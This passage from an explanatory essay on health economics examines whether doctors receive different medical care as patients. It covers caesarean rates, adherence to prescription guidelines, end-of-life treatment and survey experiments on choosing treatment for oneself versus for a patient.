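Subtracting the first line from the second eliminates t and gives o + u = 5.53. Doctors have fewer caesareans than other mothers outside the HMO but more inside it, and a dislike of surgery alone can't explain this because it would give them fewer in both places. Something that differs between the two kinds of hospital must be affecting other mothers without affecting doctors much, and pay is the obvious candidate.

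However, the subtraction gives only the sum of o and u, 5.53 points, and how that sum divides depends on doctors' tastes. If doctors have the same tastes as everyone else (t = 0), needless surgery outside the HMO comes to 2.04 points and missed surgery inside it to 3.49. If doctors dislike surgery by one point more than other people do, the figures are 1.04 and 4.49. If the difference is 2.04 points, there is no needless surgery outside the HMO, and the only fault is that HMO hospitals operate too little. Johnson and Rehavi's conclusion that about a tenth of caesareans are overuse therefore depends on doctors having ordinary tastes, and on some generous rounding.

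The estimates are also imprecise, because only 520 doctors in the sample gave birth in HMO hospitals. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.53-point estimate runs from about 1 to 10. Doctors' own rates in the two kinds of hospital do not differ significantly, but the true difference could be as much as four points. About half of the reversal comes from scheduled caesareans, for which there was no gap outside the HMO. For operations decided on during labour, where the argument is most convincing, the change is 2.64 points and could be due to chance.

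Families also choose whether to join an HMO, so the same reversal could appear if doctors who wanted surgery joined and doctors who disliked it stayed out. Johnson and Rehavi found little sign of this. In both kinds of hospital, doctors were as likely as other mothers to give birth at the hospital nearest their home, and they travelled about as far. The results barely changed when Johnson and Rehavi compared women in the same postal district. Doctors might still choose an HMO for reasons unrelated to distance.

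This study differs from work on expert mothers elsewhere, such as research by Chou and colleagues (2006) on doctors and their relatives in Taiwan or by Grytten, Skau and Sørensen (2011) on expert patients in Norway, because it compares hospitals with different payment systems. Expert mothers should have fewer caesareans than other mothers where the operation is profitable, and more where hospitals have to save money. Under a single payment system there is only one gap, and the experts' tastes could equally explain it in either direction, so a researcher needs two systems to cancel the taste term t.

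### Were doctors better off?

Fewer operations are an improvement only if the avoided ones were unnecessary. For some treatments, researchers can compare doctors' care with official guidelines, but the guidelines contain little about when to stop a slow labour, so Johnson and Rehavi looked at complications instead.

Outside the HMO, doctors' rate of serious tears was 1.15 percentage points lower than other mothers', against an average of 8.9 percent, and their rate of infection was 1.17 points lower, against an average of 4.5 percent. Their babies were slightly less likely to be injured or to need a breathing tube, but these differences were only marginally significant. Doctors' hospital charges were 2.6 percent lower than other mothers' in the same hospital. Doctors evidently did not avoid surgery by taking risks with difficult labours.

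Inside the HMO, mothers who were not doctors were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have tears and 1.8 points more likely to have severe bleeding than similar mothers elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors also had more tears there, but not more severe bleeding. Paying hospitals to avoid caesareans may therefore have harmed some mothers too, though many of them also avoided major abdominal surgery, and their babies had fewer infections and injuries.

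Outside the HMO, doctors' better results are hard to explain by fewer caesareans alone. Per 100 births, doctors had about 2 fewer caesareans and 1.2 fewer infections, so more than half of the avoided operations would have had to cause an infection to account for the difference. Doctors also had fewer tears, which is even harder to explain because tears happen in vaginal births, and doctors had more of those. They had fewer births by vacuum extraction, which may explain some of the difference in tears, and Johnson and Rehavi suggest that doctors may be better at avoiding infection after they go home. Doctors may also have been healthier, or have received better care in ways the records don't show.

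### Healthier patients and different tastes

By the recorded measures, the doctors giving birth were not healthier than the other mothers. They were about a year and a half older, and their babies were more often growing too slowly. They had fewer very large babies, which makes vaginal birth easier, but the adjusted figures account for birth weight. Differences in health are a more serious concern for operations in general. *A National Doctor Morbidity Survey* (1987), a British proposal to collect figures on doctors' operations, warned that doctors belong to the highest social class and may not have the same illnesses as everyone else.

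Doctors may also want fewer caesareans because recovery takes longer and time away from a medical practice is expensive. Johnson and Rehavi checked this by looking at other women who run their own businesses, and found about the same caesarean rates as among other educated women. Doctors were more likely than other mothers to have labour induced and to have an epidural, so they were not avoiding medical intervention in general. In Texas, the partners of male doctors in the most relevant specialties also had a lower caesarean rate, by about 1.9 percentage points, which the mother's own work can't easily explain.

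This evidence makes a large dislike of surgery unlikely, though it doesn't show that t is exactly zero. Taste is probably a bigger problem for other decisions doctors make as patients, such as how much treatment to accept before death.

### Special treatment for colleagues

An obstetrician may treat a fellow doctor differently regardless of the patient's medical knowledge. *A National Doctor Morbidity Survey* suggests that surgeons fear professional disgrace if an operation on a doctor goes wrong. An obstetrician may also expect a doctor to be less likely to sue, and so feel less need to operate as a precaution. Johnson and Rehavi think lawsuits are an unlikely explanation because the gap was slightly larger in Texas, where the law is more favorable to obstetricians and the fear of being sued should matter less.

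They admit they cannot entirely rule out professional courtesy. If obstetricians do give colleagues extra attention, it does not appear on the bill, since charges were lower when the patient was a doctor. Leaving out teaching hospitals, where a doctor might get more attention from senior staff and trainees, made little difference. They also argue that courtesy should extend to every doctor, but only those with relevant knowledge had much lower rates.

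This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the doctors Johnson and Rehavi count as well informed include obstetricians, anaesthetists and paediatricians, who are the most likely to work on a maternity ward. An obstetrician may know these doctors personally, and may take more trouble over a colleague than over a geriatrician who is a stranger.

The HMO contrast also cannot show whether doctors are protected from the effects of pay by their own knowledge or by their obstetricians' loyalty to colleagues. Suppose an obstetrician gives colleagues whatever is medically best and lets his pay influence only his advice to other patients. Doctors would then have the same caesarean rate in both kinds of hospital, while other mothers would have more caesareans outside the HMO and fewer inside it. The table shows this pattern, which could arise even if doctors and other mothers knew the same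 things. The contrast can still separate the effect of pay from that of taste, because taste stays the same when pay changes.

Ordinary patients bear an agency cost under either explanation, because the obstetrician gives them advice he would not give a colleague. This cost is large compared with his gain. A needless caesarean earns him roughly $370 at Medicare rates, while the hospital's charges rise by about $6,000 and the patient must recover from abdominal surgery. The explanations differ mainly in what would help. Better information could protect other patients too if knowledge protects doctors. But if loyalty protects them, a well-informed stranger would gain little, and changing how hospitals pay doctors would be the better remedy.

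Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps patients who are strangers to the doctor. Domenighetti and colleagues report that hysterectomies fell markedly after a public information campaign in Switzerland. In China, where doctors earn money from the drugs they prescribe, Currie and colleagues (2010) sent actors posing as patients to doctors. According to Johnson, some actors mentioned that they knew when such drugs were appropriate, and doctors gave prescriptions 25 percent more often to those who didn't mention this. The doctors were not treating colleagues, and the patients were equally healthy. But a doctor who heard the remark may have thought that the patient didn't want medicine.

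## Whether doctors as patients get more of the recommended care

If medical knowledge protects patients, doctors who fall ill should get better care of every kind, not just fewer needless operations. For example, they should take the drugs that prevent a second heart attack and refuse tests that rarely find anything. Comparing doctors with other patients gives a rough idea of how much poor care would disappear if everyone knew what a doctor knows.

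The comparison needs a standard for good care. No clear standard exists for deciding on a caesarean during labour, but expert panels have written guidelines for many ordinary treatments.

### Doctors in the American military

In *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021), Frakes, Gruber and Jena studied doctors who receive care through the US Military Health System. They had ten years of data, according to the Canadian Medical Association Journal. They chose services on which the evidence is good and experts agree, and divided them into high-value care, which patients ought to get, and low-value care, which does them little good. If ignorance is an important reason patients miss recommended care, doctors should get clearly more high-value care and clearly less low-value care than similar patients who aren't doctors.

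Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) report in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* that military doctors were only slightly more likely than other military personnel to get high-value care or avoid low-value care. Frakes, Gruber and Jena concluded that giving patients better information would do little to bring their care closer to the recommendations.

Doctors are about as well informed as patients can be, so their advantage over other patients is a rough upper limit on how much better information could increase recommended care. Suppose 60 percent of ordinary patients and 63 percent of doctors get a recommended test (these figures are invented). Giving all patients a doctor's knowledge would then raise their rate by 3 points, leaving 37 percent without the test.

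This reasoning assumes that doctors differ from other patients only in what they know. Avinger, McClary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 doctors who treat colleagues for *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians*. Seventeen agreed that these patients could get privileges other patients generally can't, though none said they changed their treatment plans. If such privileges help doctors get recommended care, even a small gap between doctors and other patients overstates the effect of doctors' knowledge.

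Doctors' habits as patients may reduce how much of the recommended care they get. *Primary Care Physician Use and Frequency of Visits Among Physicians in Ontario, Canada* compares 19,581 doctors with 97,905 matched people and finds that the doctors were less likely to be enrolled with a primary care doctor and used primary care less often. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may miss a recommended test because nobody offers it, even if she understands its value.

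The gap is much larger in the use of emergency departments. Kakani, Matecna and Chandra (2025), in *Expert Patients' Use of Avoidable Health Care*, found that doctors made 19.8 percent fewer visits than similar patients, and nurses 5.1 percent fewer, mainly because they made fewer avoidable ones. The difference in avoidable visits between doctors and other patients was largest for illnesses that usually need a prescription, and doctors often wrote their own. Kakani and colleagues therefore suggest that easier access to prescriptions may prevent more of these visits than educating patients would, even though a doctor can often tell at home whether a symptom is serious. In the five-effect sum, self-prescribing fits best under selection, because it is a difference in the patient's circumstances that more information would not remove.

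### Prescriptions in Sweden

Finkelstein and colleagues looked at a narrower range of care in far more people. They linked Swedish prescription and hospital records to population registers and checked whether patients followed 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. Six of the guidelines concern antibiotics, 20 concern people aged 75 and over, 20 apply after particular diagnoses, and 17 cover drugs to avoid in pregnancy.

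The researchers counted a patient as having access to expertise if she, her partner, or any of her parents or children was a doctor. Of the 5.9 million people in the study, 149,399 had such access at some point. Swedish patients pay little for drugs, so cost is unlikely to stop many of them from following a guideline.

For each guideline, Finkelstein and colleagues identified the people it applied to. One guideline recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, 12 to 18 months after a heart attack. They applied it to everyone with a first recorded hospital diagnosis of a heart attack, and counted patients as following it if they bought a statin in that period. They then compared people with and without access to expertise, adjusting for age, sex, income, education, municipality and number of children. When they averaged the results, they gave more weight to guidelines that apply to more people.

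Patients without access to expertise followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for similar patients with access, a difference of 3.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 4.1). Patients with access had lower adherence to 41 of the 63 guidelines, and 20 of those differences were statistically significant. They had significantly higher adherence to only three.

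The gap was largest for the doctors themselves:

| Who counts as having access to expertise | Gap in adherence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors only | −8.4 |
| Doctors and their close family | −3.8 |
| Close family only, leaving doctors out of the sample | −1.8 |
| Doctors, close family and extended family | −1.6 |
| Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and their close family | −0.9 |

If patients broke guidelines mainly because they didn't know or understand them, doctors should have followed them most often.

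### Why doctors follow fewer guidelines

Income doesn't seem to explain why doctors and their families follow guidelines less than other people. Better-off people generally follow guidelines more, so doctors' incomes should raise their adherence. Consistent with this, the gap became slightly smaller when Finkelstein and colleagues stopped adjusting for income and education. They also compared people with access to many other specialised occupations. Adherence tended to be higher in groups with higher incomes, but doctors and their families adhered far less than their incomes would predict.

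Differences in health are harder to rule out. Doctors and their families tend to be healthier, which should make it easier for them to follow a guideline that involves giving something up for someone else's sake, such as going without a drug during pregnancy because it might harm the fetus. Adjusting for earlier diagnoses of five serious conditions made little difference, but milder illnesses could still matter.

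Doctors' families followed guidelines less often than other people did, by 3.4 points for the 30 guidelines against taking a drug and 2.9 points for the 27 in favour of taking one. They also use more prescription drugs, perhaps because they are more comfortable with them or can get them more easily. That would explain why they break guidelines against a drug, but not why they fall short on guidelines in favour of one.

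Doctors' ability to write their own prescriptions could explain part of this. A doctor who prescribes for herself doesn't need anyone else to agree that she should take a drug, while other patients need their doctor's agreement. The Swedish records don't identify the prescriber, so Finkelstein and colleagues couldn't check this. But self-prescribing should make it easier to take a recommended drug, so it can't explain the 2.9-point shortfall.

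Finkelstein and colleagues' remaining explanation is that patients with expertise have the information or confidence to ignore guidelines that they don't think are in their interest. If so, the gap should be larger where the evidence for a guideline is weaker. To test this for pregnancy guidelines, they compared drugs in Sweden's class C, which pregnant women should use only when clearly needed, with those in class D, which they should not use at all. For the other guidelines, except those on antibiotics, they used ratings from UpToDate, an American reference service for doctors.

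| Guidelines | Gap where evidence is weaker | Gap where evidence is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (class C and class D drugs) | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Elderly patients and particular diagnoses (UpToDate ratings) | −3.7 | −3.4 |

The difference for pregnancy is statistically significant, but the one for UpToDate ratings is very small and could be due to chance. If doctors' families broke guidelines mainly because they could see that the evidence was poor, the gap should nearly disappear where the evidence is good, but it is still 3.4 points there.

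Finkelstein and colleagues also expected a large gap for guidelines that protect the public more than the patient. Under the antibiotic guidelines, doctors should generally start with a narrow-spectrum drug, which kills fewer kinds of bacteria, so that the broader drugs keep working for everyone. The gap was largest for these guidelines, at −5.2 points, and smallest for pregnancy, at −2.1.

This ranking depends on how the gap is measured. Patients with access broke the antibiotic guidelines about 52 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for those without access, which is 11 percent more often. For pregnancy, the figures work out to roughly 14.6 and 12.5 percent, or 17 percent more often. In relative terms, the gap is smaller for antibiotics than for pregnancy. Doctors' families probably have good reasons for breaking some guidelines, but these tests don't show that such reasons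 account for most of the gap.

The Swedish result also doesn't prove that teaching patients about guidelines is useless. Expertise may raise adherence by *a* points, because people understand what they should take, and lower it by *b* points, because they feel able to overrule the advice. The gap measures only the difference:

a − b = −3.8

If *b* were 10, *a* would be 6.2, and a campaign that explained the guidelines to people who aren't doctors might achieve that 6.2-point gain.

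Measuring *a* on its own requires a guideline that patients have little reason to overrule. Taking statins after a heart attack comes fairly close, since the patient benefits. Among patients without access to expertise, 53.2 percent followed this guideline, and access raised that by only 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 3.0. Better knowledge would therefore close perhaps 3 points at most of the 47-point gap to full adherence, unless many doctors and their relatives had stopped taking statins because of side effects.

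### Guidelines and experts' choices as rival standards

Frakes, Gruber and Jena judge the care doctors receive against the recommendations, whereas Bronnenberg and colleagues, who studied pharmacists, judge other shoppers against what the experts buy. Shapiro, who worked on both the pharmacist study and the Swedish one, says with his co-authors that it is unclear whether experts' behaviour is the right benchmark for prescriptions. A well-informed patient may know that a general guideline doesn't fit her case.

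Suppose a drug gives 70 of every 100 patients an extra 10 days of good health, but the other 30 react badly to it and lose 5 days each. Treating all 100 gains 700 − 150 = 550 days, so a guideline recommending the drug is sensible. Ordinary patients follow the guideline 54 percent of the time, more or less at random, and gain 0.54 × 550 = 297 days. Doctors follow it 50 percent of the time. If they can tell who will react badly, all 50 who take the drug are people it helps, and they gain 500 days. If they are merely overconfident and skip the drug at random, they gain 275 days.

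Care follows the guideline for 54 percent of ordinary patients and 50 percent of doctors. A researcher who trusts the guideline will report that doctors get slightly worse care than their patients. One who trusts the doctors will report that 4 in every 100 ordinary patients take a drug that a better-informed person would have refused. The gap can't show which researcher is right. Two groups could also follow a guideline equally often even though one is much better at choosing when to depart from it. The military doctors may have had better reasons for their exceptions than other patients did.

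For antibiotics, both standards can be right because one serves the patient and the other serves the public. A broad-spectrum drug may be good for a sick child but make resistant bacteria more likely for everyone else. If a doctor prescribes a narrower drug, the child gets slightly worse treatment than a doctor's own child might get. Under the definition of agency cost, this is a loss to the patient because another decision would have served her better. But the doctor gained nothing and the public was better off. Anyone who uses experts' own choices as the standard will count the doctor's restraint as a fault.

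In *Improving Patient Care Using Clinical Guidelines and Judgement*, Manski (2017) argues that no welfare analysis supports the common belief that following guidelines is always better than leaving decisions to individual doctors. He would treat clinical judgement as a problem of deciding under uncertainty, which has several reasonable solutions but no single best one. This seems a fair objection to using guidelines as the only standard, but it doesn't show that doctors' own choices are a better standard.

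Evidence on patients' health is more useful here, but it is mixed. Finkelstein and colleagues cite three recent studies in which patients did worse when practitioners departed from prescribing guidelines. Those studies looked at patients in general, and a doctor may know more about her own body than about theirs. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise* (Chen, Persson and Polyakova, 2022) as evidence that Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall. Such families could be healthier because they look after themselves better in other ways, even if breaking drug guidelines harms them.

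Families with a doctor also differ from others in ways unrelated to medicine. Some countries have used lotteries to decide who gets into medical school, so researchers can compare the families of applicants who won with the families of those who lost. Anderson, Diris and colleagues found in *Can Personal Access to Medical Expertise Overcome Vaccine Hesitancy?* (2026) that having a doctor in the family made people over 59 more likely to follow the official advice to get a second COVID-19 booster. This is the opposite of the usual Swedish pattern. This result would make sense if doctors encourage relatives to follow advice that clearly benefits them, since older people have the most to gain from a booster.

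Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022), in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, used Dutch lotteries with almost 22,000 participants. They concluded that having a child who is a doctor is not an important cause of differences in parents' use of health care or in their mortality. If a doctor's advice had made parents' decisions much better or much worse, their death rates should have differed from those of other parents. But these parents were not doctors, and the Swedish gap was largest among patients who were doctors themselves.

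## Doctors' own care at the end of life

Doctors might also use their knowledge to refuse treatment that only prolongs dying, a benefit that would not appear in death rates. Ken Murray, a family doctor in California, made this idea famous with his essay "How Doctors Die", which the website Zócalo Public Square published in November 2011. The essay, reprinted as *Death With Dignity* (Murray, 2012), tells the story of Charlie, an orthopaedist with pancreatic cancer. His surgeon had invented an operation that raised the chance of surviving five years from 5 to 15 percent, though with a poor quality of life. Charlie went home the next day, closed his practice, and died several months later without surgery, chemotherapy or radiation.

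Murray says doctors give patients a great deal of care they would not want for themselves. This would be a self-client gap in the strictest sense, because the same doctor chooses one thing for herself and provides another to her patients.

He relied mostly on memory. According to KFF Health News' *A Terrible Way To End Someone's Life*, he noticed the pattern when a colleague died at home and he couldn't remember any other colleague who had died in hospital. The other doctors he asked agreed. But doctors easily lose touch with colleagues who retired decades before they died.

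Murray attributes the overtreatment of patients partly to an information effect, because frightened relatives ask for "everything" without knowing what is reasonable. He also describes two incentive effects. Some doctors provide pointless treatment because they earn a fee for each service, but he thinks more do so because they are afraid of being sued. He once turned off the life support of a patient named Jack, who had put in writing that he never wanted it. Leaving it on would have earned Murray a little more money and cost Medicare another $500,000.

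### What doctors say they want

In 2022 and 2023, Mroz and colleagues asked 1,157 doctors in eight jurisdictions in North America, Europe and Australia what they would want for themselves if they had cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Fewer than 1 percent favoured cardiopulmonary resuscitation or mechanical ventilation, according to epocrates' summary of the results, *Physicians favor comfort over life-sustaining practices at end of life* (2025). About half considered euthanasia a good or very good option.

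Other surveys have similar results. *How do intensive care physicians wish to die* surveyed 296 intensive care doctors in Türkiye, who imagined having an incurable illness. In that situation, 88.5 percent would refuse CPR, 83.1 percent chemotherapy that could not cure them, and 75.7 percent long-term ventilation. Only 28.8 percent of the doctors invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

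These surveys asked only doctors, so they can't show that doctors and their patients want different things. Most Americans would also prefer to die at home (PhillyVoice, *Most Americans prefer to die at home*, 2026). Murray contrasts the care doctors want with the care patients get, which may not be what patients want.

Doctors' wishes also depend on where they live. Support for euthanasia in the Mroz survey ranged from 37 percent in the US state of Georgia and 38 percent in Italy to 81 percent in Belgium. In the cancer scenario, the odds that a doctor favoured euthanasia were about three times as high in places that allow both euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. Doctors in Italy and Belgium presumably know much the same things about cancer, so their disagreement must come largely from law and culture. A researcher who wanted to use experts' wishes as the standard for everyone would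 therefore have to choose which country's experts to use.

### What happens to doctors who die

Five studies have compared the last months of doctors with those of other people. Two appeared in the same issue of the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2016. Blecker and colleagues used American census records linked to nearly 500,000 deaths between 1979 and 2011. They sorted people into doctors, other health workers, others with higher education, and everyone else (Sinclair 2016, *Maybe Doctors Don't Die Differently Than Everyone Else*).

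Weissman and colleagues studied people aged 65 or over who died in Massachusetts, Michigan, Utah or Vermont between 2004 and 2011. All had Medicare coverage outside an HMO. The sample included 2,396 doctors, 2,081 lawyers and 666,579 members of the general population, according to Harvard Medical School.

*How U.S. Doctors Die* (Matlock, Yamashita and colleagues, 2016) compared 9,947 doctors with a national random sample of 192,006 other Medicare patients. *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians* (Wunsch, Scales and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison in Ontario, Canada, where everyone has public health coverage. It matched 2,507 doctors with 7,513 other people of the same age and sex who lived in the same health region and in neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

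In the largest and most recent study, Patel and colleagues (2026) analysed about 11.2 million American deaths between 2020 and 2023, of which 45,424 were doctors'. HealthDay (2026) reports that 44.2 percent of doctors, compared with 40.6 percent of the general population, died at home or in a hospice, which offers comfort instead of attempts at a cure.

| Deaths studied | Outcome | Doctors | Others |
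|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979–2011 | Died in hospital | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| | Died in any facility, including hospitals | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Four American states, 2004–2011 | Died in hospital | 27.9% | 32.0% |
| | Surgery in last six months | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| | Intensive care in last six months | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| American Medicare patients, 2008–2010 | Died in hospital | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| | Intensive care in last six months | 34.6% | 34.3% |
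| | Hospice care in last six months | 46.4% | 43.2% |
| Ontario, 2004–2015 | Died at home | 42.8% | 39.0% |
| | Intensive care in last six months | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| | Palliative care in last six months | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| United States, 2020–2023 | Died at home or in hospice | 44.2% | 40.6% |

Most of these differences are under 5 percentage points. Doctors died in hospital a little less often and used more hospice and palliative care, as Murray would expect. But in Ontario they had more intensive care, and 11.9 percent of them died in an intensive care unit, compared with 10.0 percent of non-doctors. In the national Medicare sample, about the same share of doctors and non-doctors had intensive care, but doctors spent an average of 3.1 days in it, compared with 2.8 for non-doctors.

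Researchers disagree about how to read such figures. Weissman said in Harvard Medical School's report that his analysis "confirms what we've long speculated" about doctors avoiding intensive treatment. A few months later, Stacy Fischer, senior author of the national Medicare study, called the story that doctors die differently "false" in *Study debunks myth, reveals physicians use same end-of-life care as everyone else*, published by Becker's Hospital Review. Both teams studied Medicare patients who died in roughly the same years.

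### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Someone can spend a week in intensive care and then enter a hospice, so doctors can have more of both than other people. The place of death is an even less reliable sign of how much treatment a person accepted. In Blecker's figures, doctors were 9.1 percentage points less likely than others to die in any facility, but only 2.1 points less likely to die in a hospital. The other 7 points come from nursing homes and similar places, where 25 percent of doctors died, compared with 32 percent of others.

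Avoiding a nursing home probably depends more on money, or on having a healthy spouse, than on refusing treatment. Ontario's spending figures fit this explanation. Wunsch and colleagues found that in the last six months of life, doctors received an average of C$3,093 of home care and C$2,557 of long-term care, compared with C$2,291 and C$3,913 for other people. The total cost was about the same for both groups. The researchers matched people on neighbourhood income but not on whether anyone at home could look after them.

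The results also depend on the period studied. About 40 percent of the people in Blecker's study died in hospital, but Sinclair cites 25 percent for Medicare patients who died in 2009. An average over three decades may therefore be a poor estimate for doctors who die today. Patel's study period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had little choice about where they died. Of the doctors who died of COVID-19, 13.0 percent died at home or in a hospice, compared with 64.3 percent of those who died of cancer.

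The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. Weissman and colleagues included lawyers because they resemble doctors in education and social position. They found that 32.7 percent of lawyers died in hospital, slightly more than the general population's 32.0 percent and well above the doctors' 27.9 percent. This suggests that education and social position don't explain the doctors' lower rate. The lawyers' rate also doesn't fit the suggestion by Holly Prigerson, the study's senior author, that both doctors and lawyers have the resources to die at home.

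Doctors and lawyers did not differ significantly in surgery, intensive care, hospice use or spending. But each group had only about 2,000 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 percentage points, roughly the gap between doctors and the general population in surgery and in intensive care.

Patel's much larger sample also suggests that education and social position explain little. Among lawyers, engineers and scientists, 41.1 percent died at home or in a hospice, only half a point more than in the general population. Sinclair remarks that Murray's reasoning should apply to nurses too, since they also see many patients die. But the rate for registered nurses was 41.8 percent, only 1.2 points above the general population's, while the doctors' rate was 3.6 points above it, so seeing patients die is apparently not enough to make a large difference.

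Wong and Dowling (2026), in *Physicians slightly more likely to die at home or hospice*, describe the difference between doctors and the general population as not statistically significant, but their figures show that it is. The 95 percent confidence interval for doctors runs from 43.7 to 44.6 percent, well above the general population's 40.6 percent. More importantly, they caution that Patel and colleagues could not adjust for income, education or insurance.

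Wunsch and colleagues concluded that doctors were no more likely than others to die at home. But they found a gap of 3.8 points, nearly the same as Patel's, before adjusting for the fact that the doctors in Ontario had fewer other illnesses. After the adjustment, they estimated that doctors were 4 percent more likely to die at home, with a confidence interval from 1 percent less likely to 9 percent more likely. Patel's figures work out at 9 percent more likely, so the two studies barely conflict, and doctors probably do die at home slightly more often.

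The evidence that doctors avoid intensive care at the end of life is weaker. They received it less often than other people in Weissman's four states, but not in the national Medicare sample, and in Ontario they received it more often.

### Why wishes and care differ

Almost none of the doctors in the Mroz survey wanted a ventilator, but 13.8 percent of the Ontario doctors were on one at some point in their last six months, compared with 13.5 percent of other people. Among those who went into hospital during that time, only 2.9 percent of doctors and 3.3 percent of others received CPR there. Most doctors avoided CPR, as they say they want to, but nearly all other people avoided it too.

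One reason for the difference between the care doctors say they want and the care they get is that surveys describe the illness as incurable. In practice, a doctor with severe pneumonia doesn't know whether a ventilator will give her several more years or only prolong her death. Suppose ventilators save 70 of every 100 such patients. She might sensibly accept one, but if she is among the 30 who die, researchers will count it as intensive treatment at the end of life, and their data won't include the 70 who survive.

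Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for cancer patients, who often have time to plan. Wunsch and colleagues looked separately at 457 doctors with cancer and found that 37.6 percent died at home, compared with 28.6 percent of similar patients. But 37.9 percent of the doctors had chemotherapy in their last six months, compared with 29.8 percent of the others. Some of the doctors may have hoped for a cure when they started treatment. Even so, Charlie's refusal does not look typical of doctors with cancer.

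Age may also matter. The Turkish doctors were 44 on average, while the doctors in the national Medicare sample died at 83. Matlock and colleagues considered whether younger generations of doctors, trained when hospice care was already common, might choose differently, but their figures gave little support to this idea. Among people who died between 65 and 74, 34.6 percent of doctors and 35.8 percent of others used a hospice, and doctors used hospices more only in the older age groups. They also raise the possibility that doctors fear death as much as anyone. A healthy person of 44 may not foresee how much a few more weeks will matter to her when she is ill.

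A dying doctor often can't make her own treatment decisions, and her relatives may ask for care she wouldn't have wanted. Even clear instructions may not prevent unwanted treatment. Jack, the patient in Murray's essay, had documented his wishes, but he arrived at the emergency room unconscious and without his wife, and the staff put him on life support.

Local hospital customs may affect care at the end of life more than being a doctor does. Widera compares the gap between doctors and other people with the differences between regions of the United States. Doctors spent 0.3 days more in intensive care than others during their last six months. Medicare patients overall averaged about 9 days in Miami and 1 day in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Comparing two extremes exaggerates the influence of location, but even a tenth of that 8-day difference would be larger than the gap between doctors and others.

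### Doctors' own patients are missing

None of the five studies can test Murray's claim that doctors give treatment they would refuse for themselves. That would require comparing each doctor's own care with the care she gave her patients. The studies compare doctors who died with other people who died, and other doctors treated both groups.

As with the births, hospitals generally have the same financial incentives for both groups, so the comparison can reveal harm from those incentives only if doctors resist them better than other patients do. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have a stay in intensive care that they would have refused if they had understood what it involved. If doctors avoid all such stays, the gap will be 10 percentage points. If hospitals routinely send doctors to intensive care along with everyone else, the gap will be zero, although 10 in every 100 patients still get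 care they would have refused. The small gaps in these studies therefore don't show that patients get good advice. Matlock and colleagues are most concerned that the health care system may determine how people die, whatever patients and their doctors want.

A large gap would not prove an agency cost either. Charlie turned down an extra 10 percent chance of surviving for five years because he expected those years to be unpleasant. A patient who knew the same odds could reasonably have accepted the operation. The difference between them would be a preference effect, and a surgeon who would have refused the operation himself would have done nothing wrong by performing it on the patient. But if the patient agreed only because nobody told him about the poor quality of life, the surgeon's silence would have caused an agency cost. Hospital and insurance records look the same in both cases.

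Using doctors' care as the standard would also imply, strangely, that ordinary patients in Ontario should have more intensive care, more surgical feeding tubes and, if they have cancer, more chemotherapy, as well as more palliative care. It seems more likely that doctors get more of several kinds of care because they know how to get it. Wunsch and colleagues suggest that friends and colleagues may help doctors obtain palliative and home care, which would be a selection effect. They also suggest that people who become doctors may be more inclined towards action and treatment than other people, which would be a preference effect.

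The two American studies of Medicare patients left out people in HMOs, so neither can compare payment arrangements as Johnson and Rehavi did to separate the effects of pay and taste. Matlock and colleagues also note that doctors who want less aggressive care may have been more likely to join HMOs, which would leave too few of them in the sample.

Wunsch and colleagues cite a 1997 survey by Gramelspacher and colleagues that asked doctors and their own patients which of six treatments they would want if they were terminally ill, but it recorded only their wishes. Some randomised surveys come closer to testing Murray's claim by asking doctors either to choose for themselves or to advise a patient in the same imagined case.

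## Experiments on choosing for oneself and for others

A doctor answering a survey earns nothing from the treatment she picks, so fees can't explain a difference between what she would choose for herself and what she would recommend to a patient. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, looked for such a difference among American general internists and family doctors. They randomly assigned each doctor either to imagine being the patient and choose a treatment or to recommend one to a patient.

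### Colon cancer and bird flu

Each doctor read one of two imaginary cases. Some chose between two operations for colon cancer, and others decided whether to use immunoglobulin, an antibody treatment, against a new strain of avian influenza. In both cases, one option led to more deaths and the other to serious side effects. The table shows what would happen to 100 patients under each option.

| Case and option | Die | Survive with side effects | Survive without them |
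|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer, operation A | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Colon cancer, operation B | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Influenza, immunoglobulin | 6 | 4 | 90 |
| Influenza, no treatment | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Operation A can lead to a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, intermittent bowel obstruction or a wound infection. *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (2006) gives the risk of each as 1 percent. It is by Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, who had used the same pair of operations in earlier surveys. Immunoglobulin reduces deaths from the flu from 10 to 5 and the number of patients who need a hospital stay from 30 to 15, but the treatment itself kills one patient and leaves four with permanent paralysis, usually of the legs.

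In the cancer case, 37.8 percent of doctors chose operation B for themselves, but only 24.5 percent recommended it to a patient. In the flu case, 62.9 percent would have gone without immunoglobulin themselves, and 48.5 percent recommended that a patient do so. Doctors were therefore 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to accept the higher risk of death for themselves than to recommend it to a patient.

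The cancer result is imprecise because only 242 doctors answered. If half of them were in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 25 points. For the 698 doctors in the flu case, it runs from about 7 to 22. Gupta (2011) reports in *What Would You Do, Doc?* that the researchers approached 500 doctors for the cancer case and 1,600 for the flu case, so fewer than half replied in each. Nonresponse matters less than usual here because random assignment should make the two groups alike regardless of who replied.

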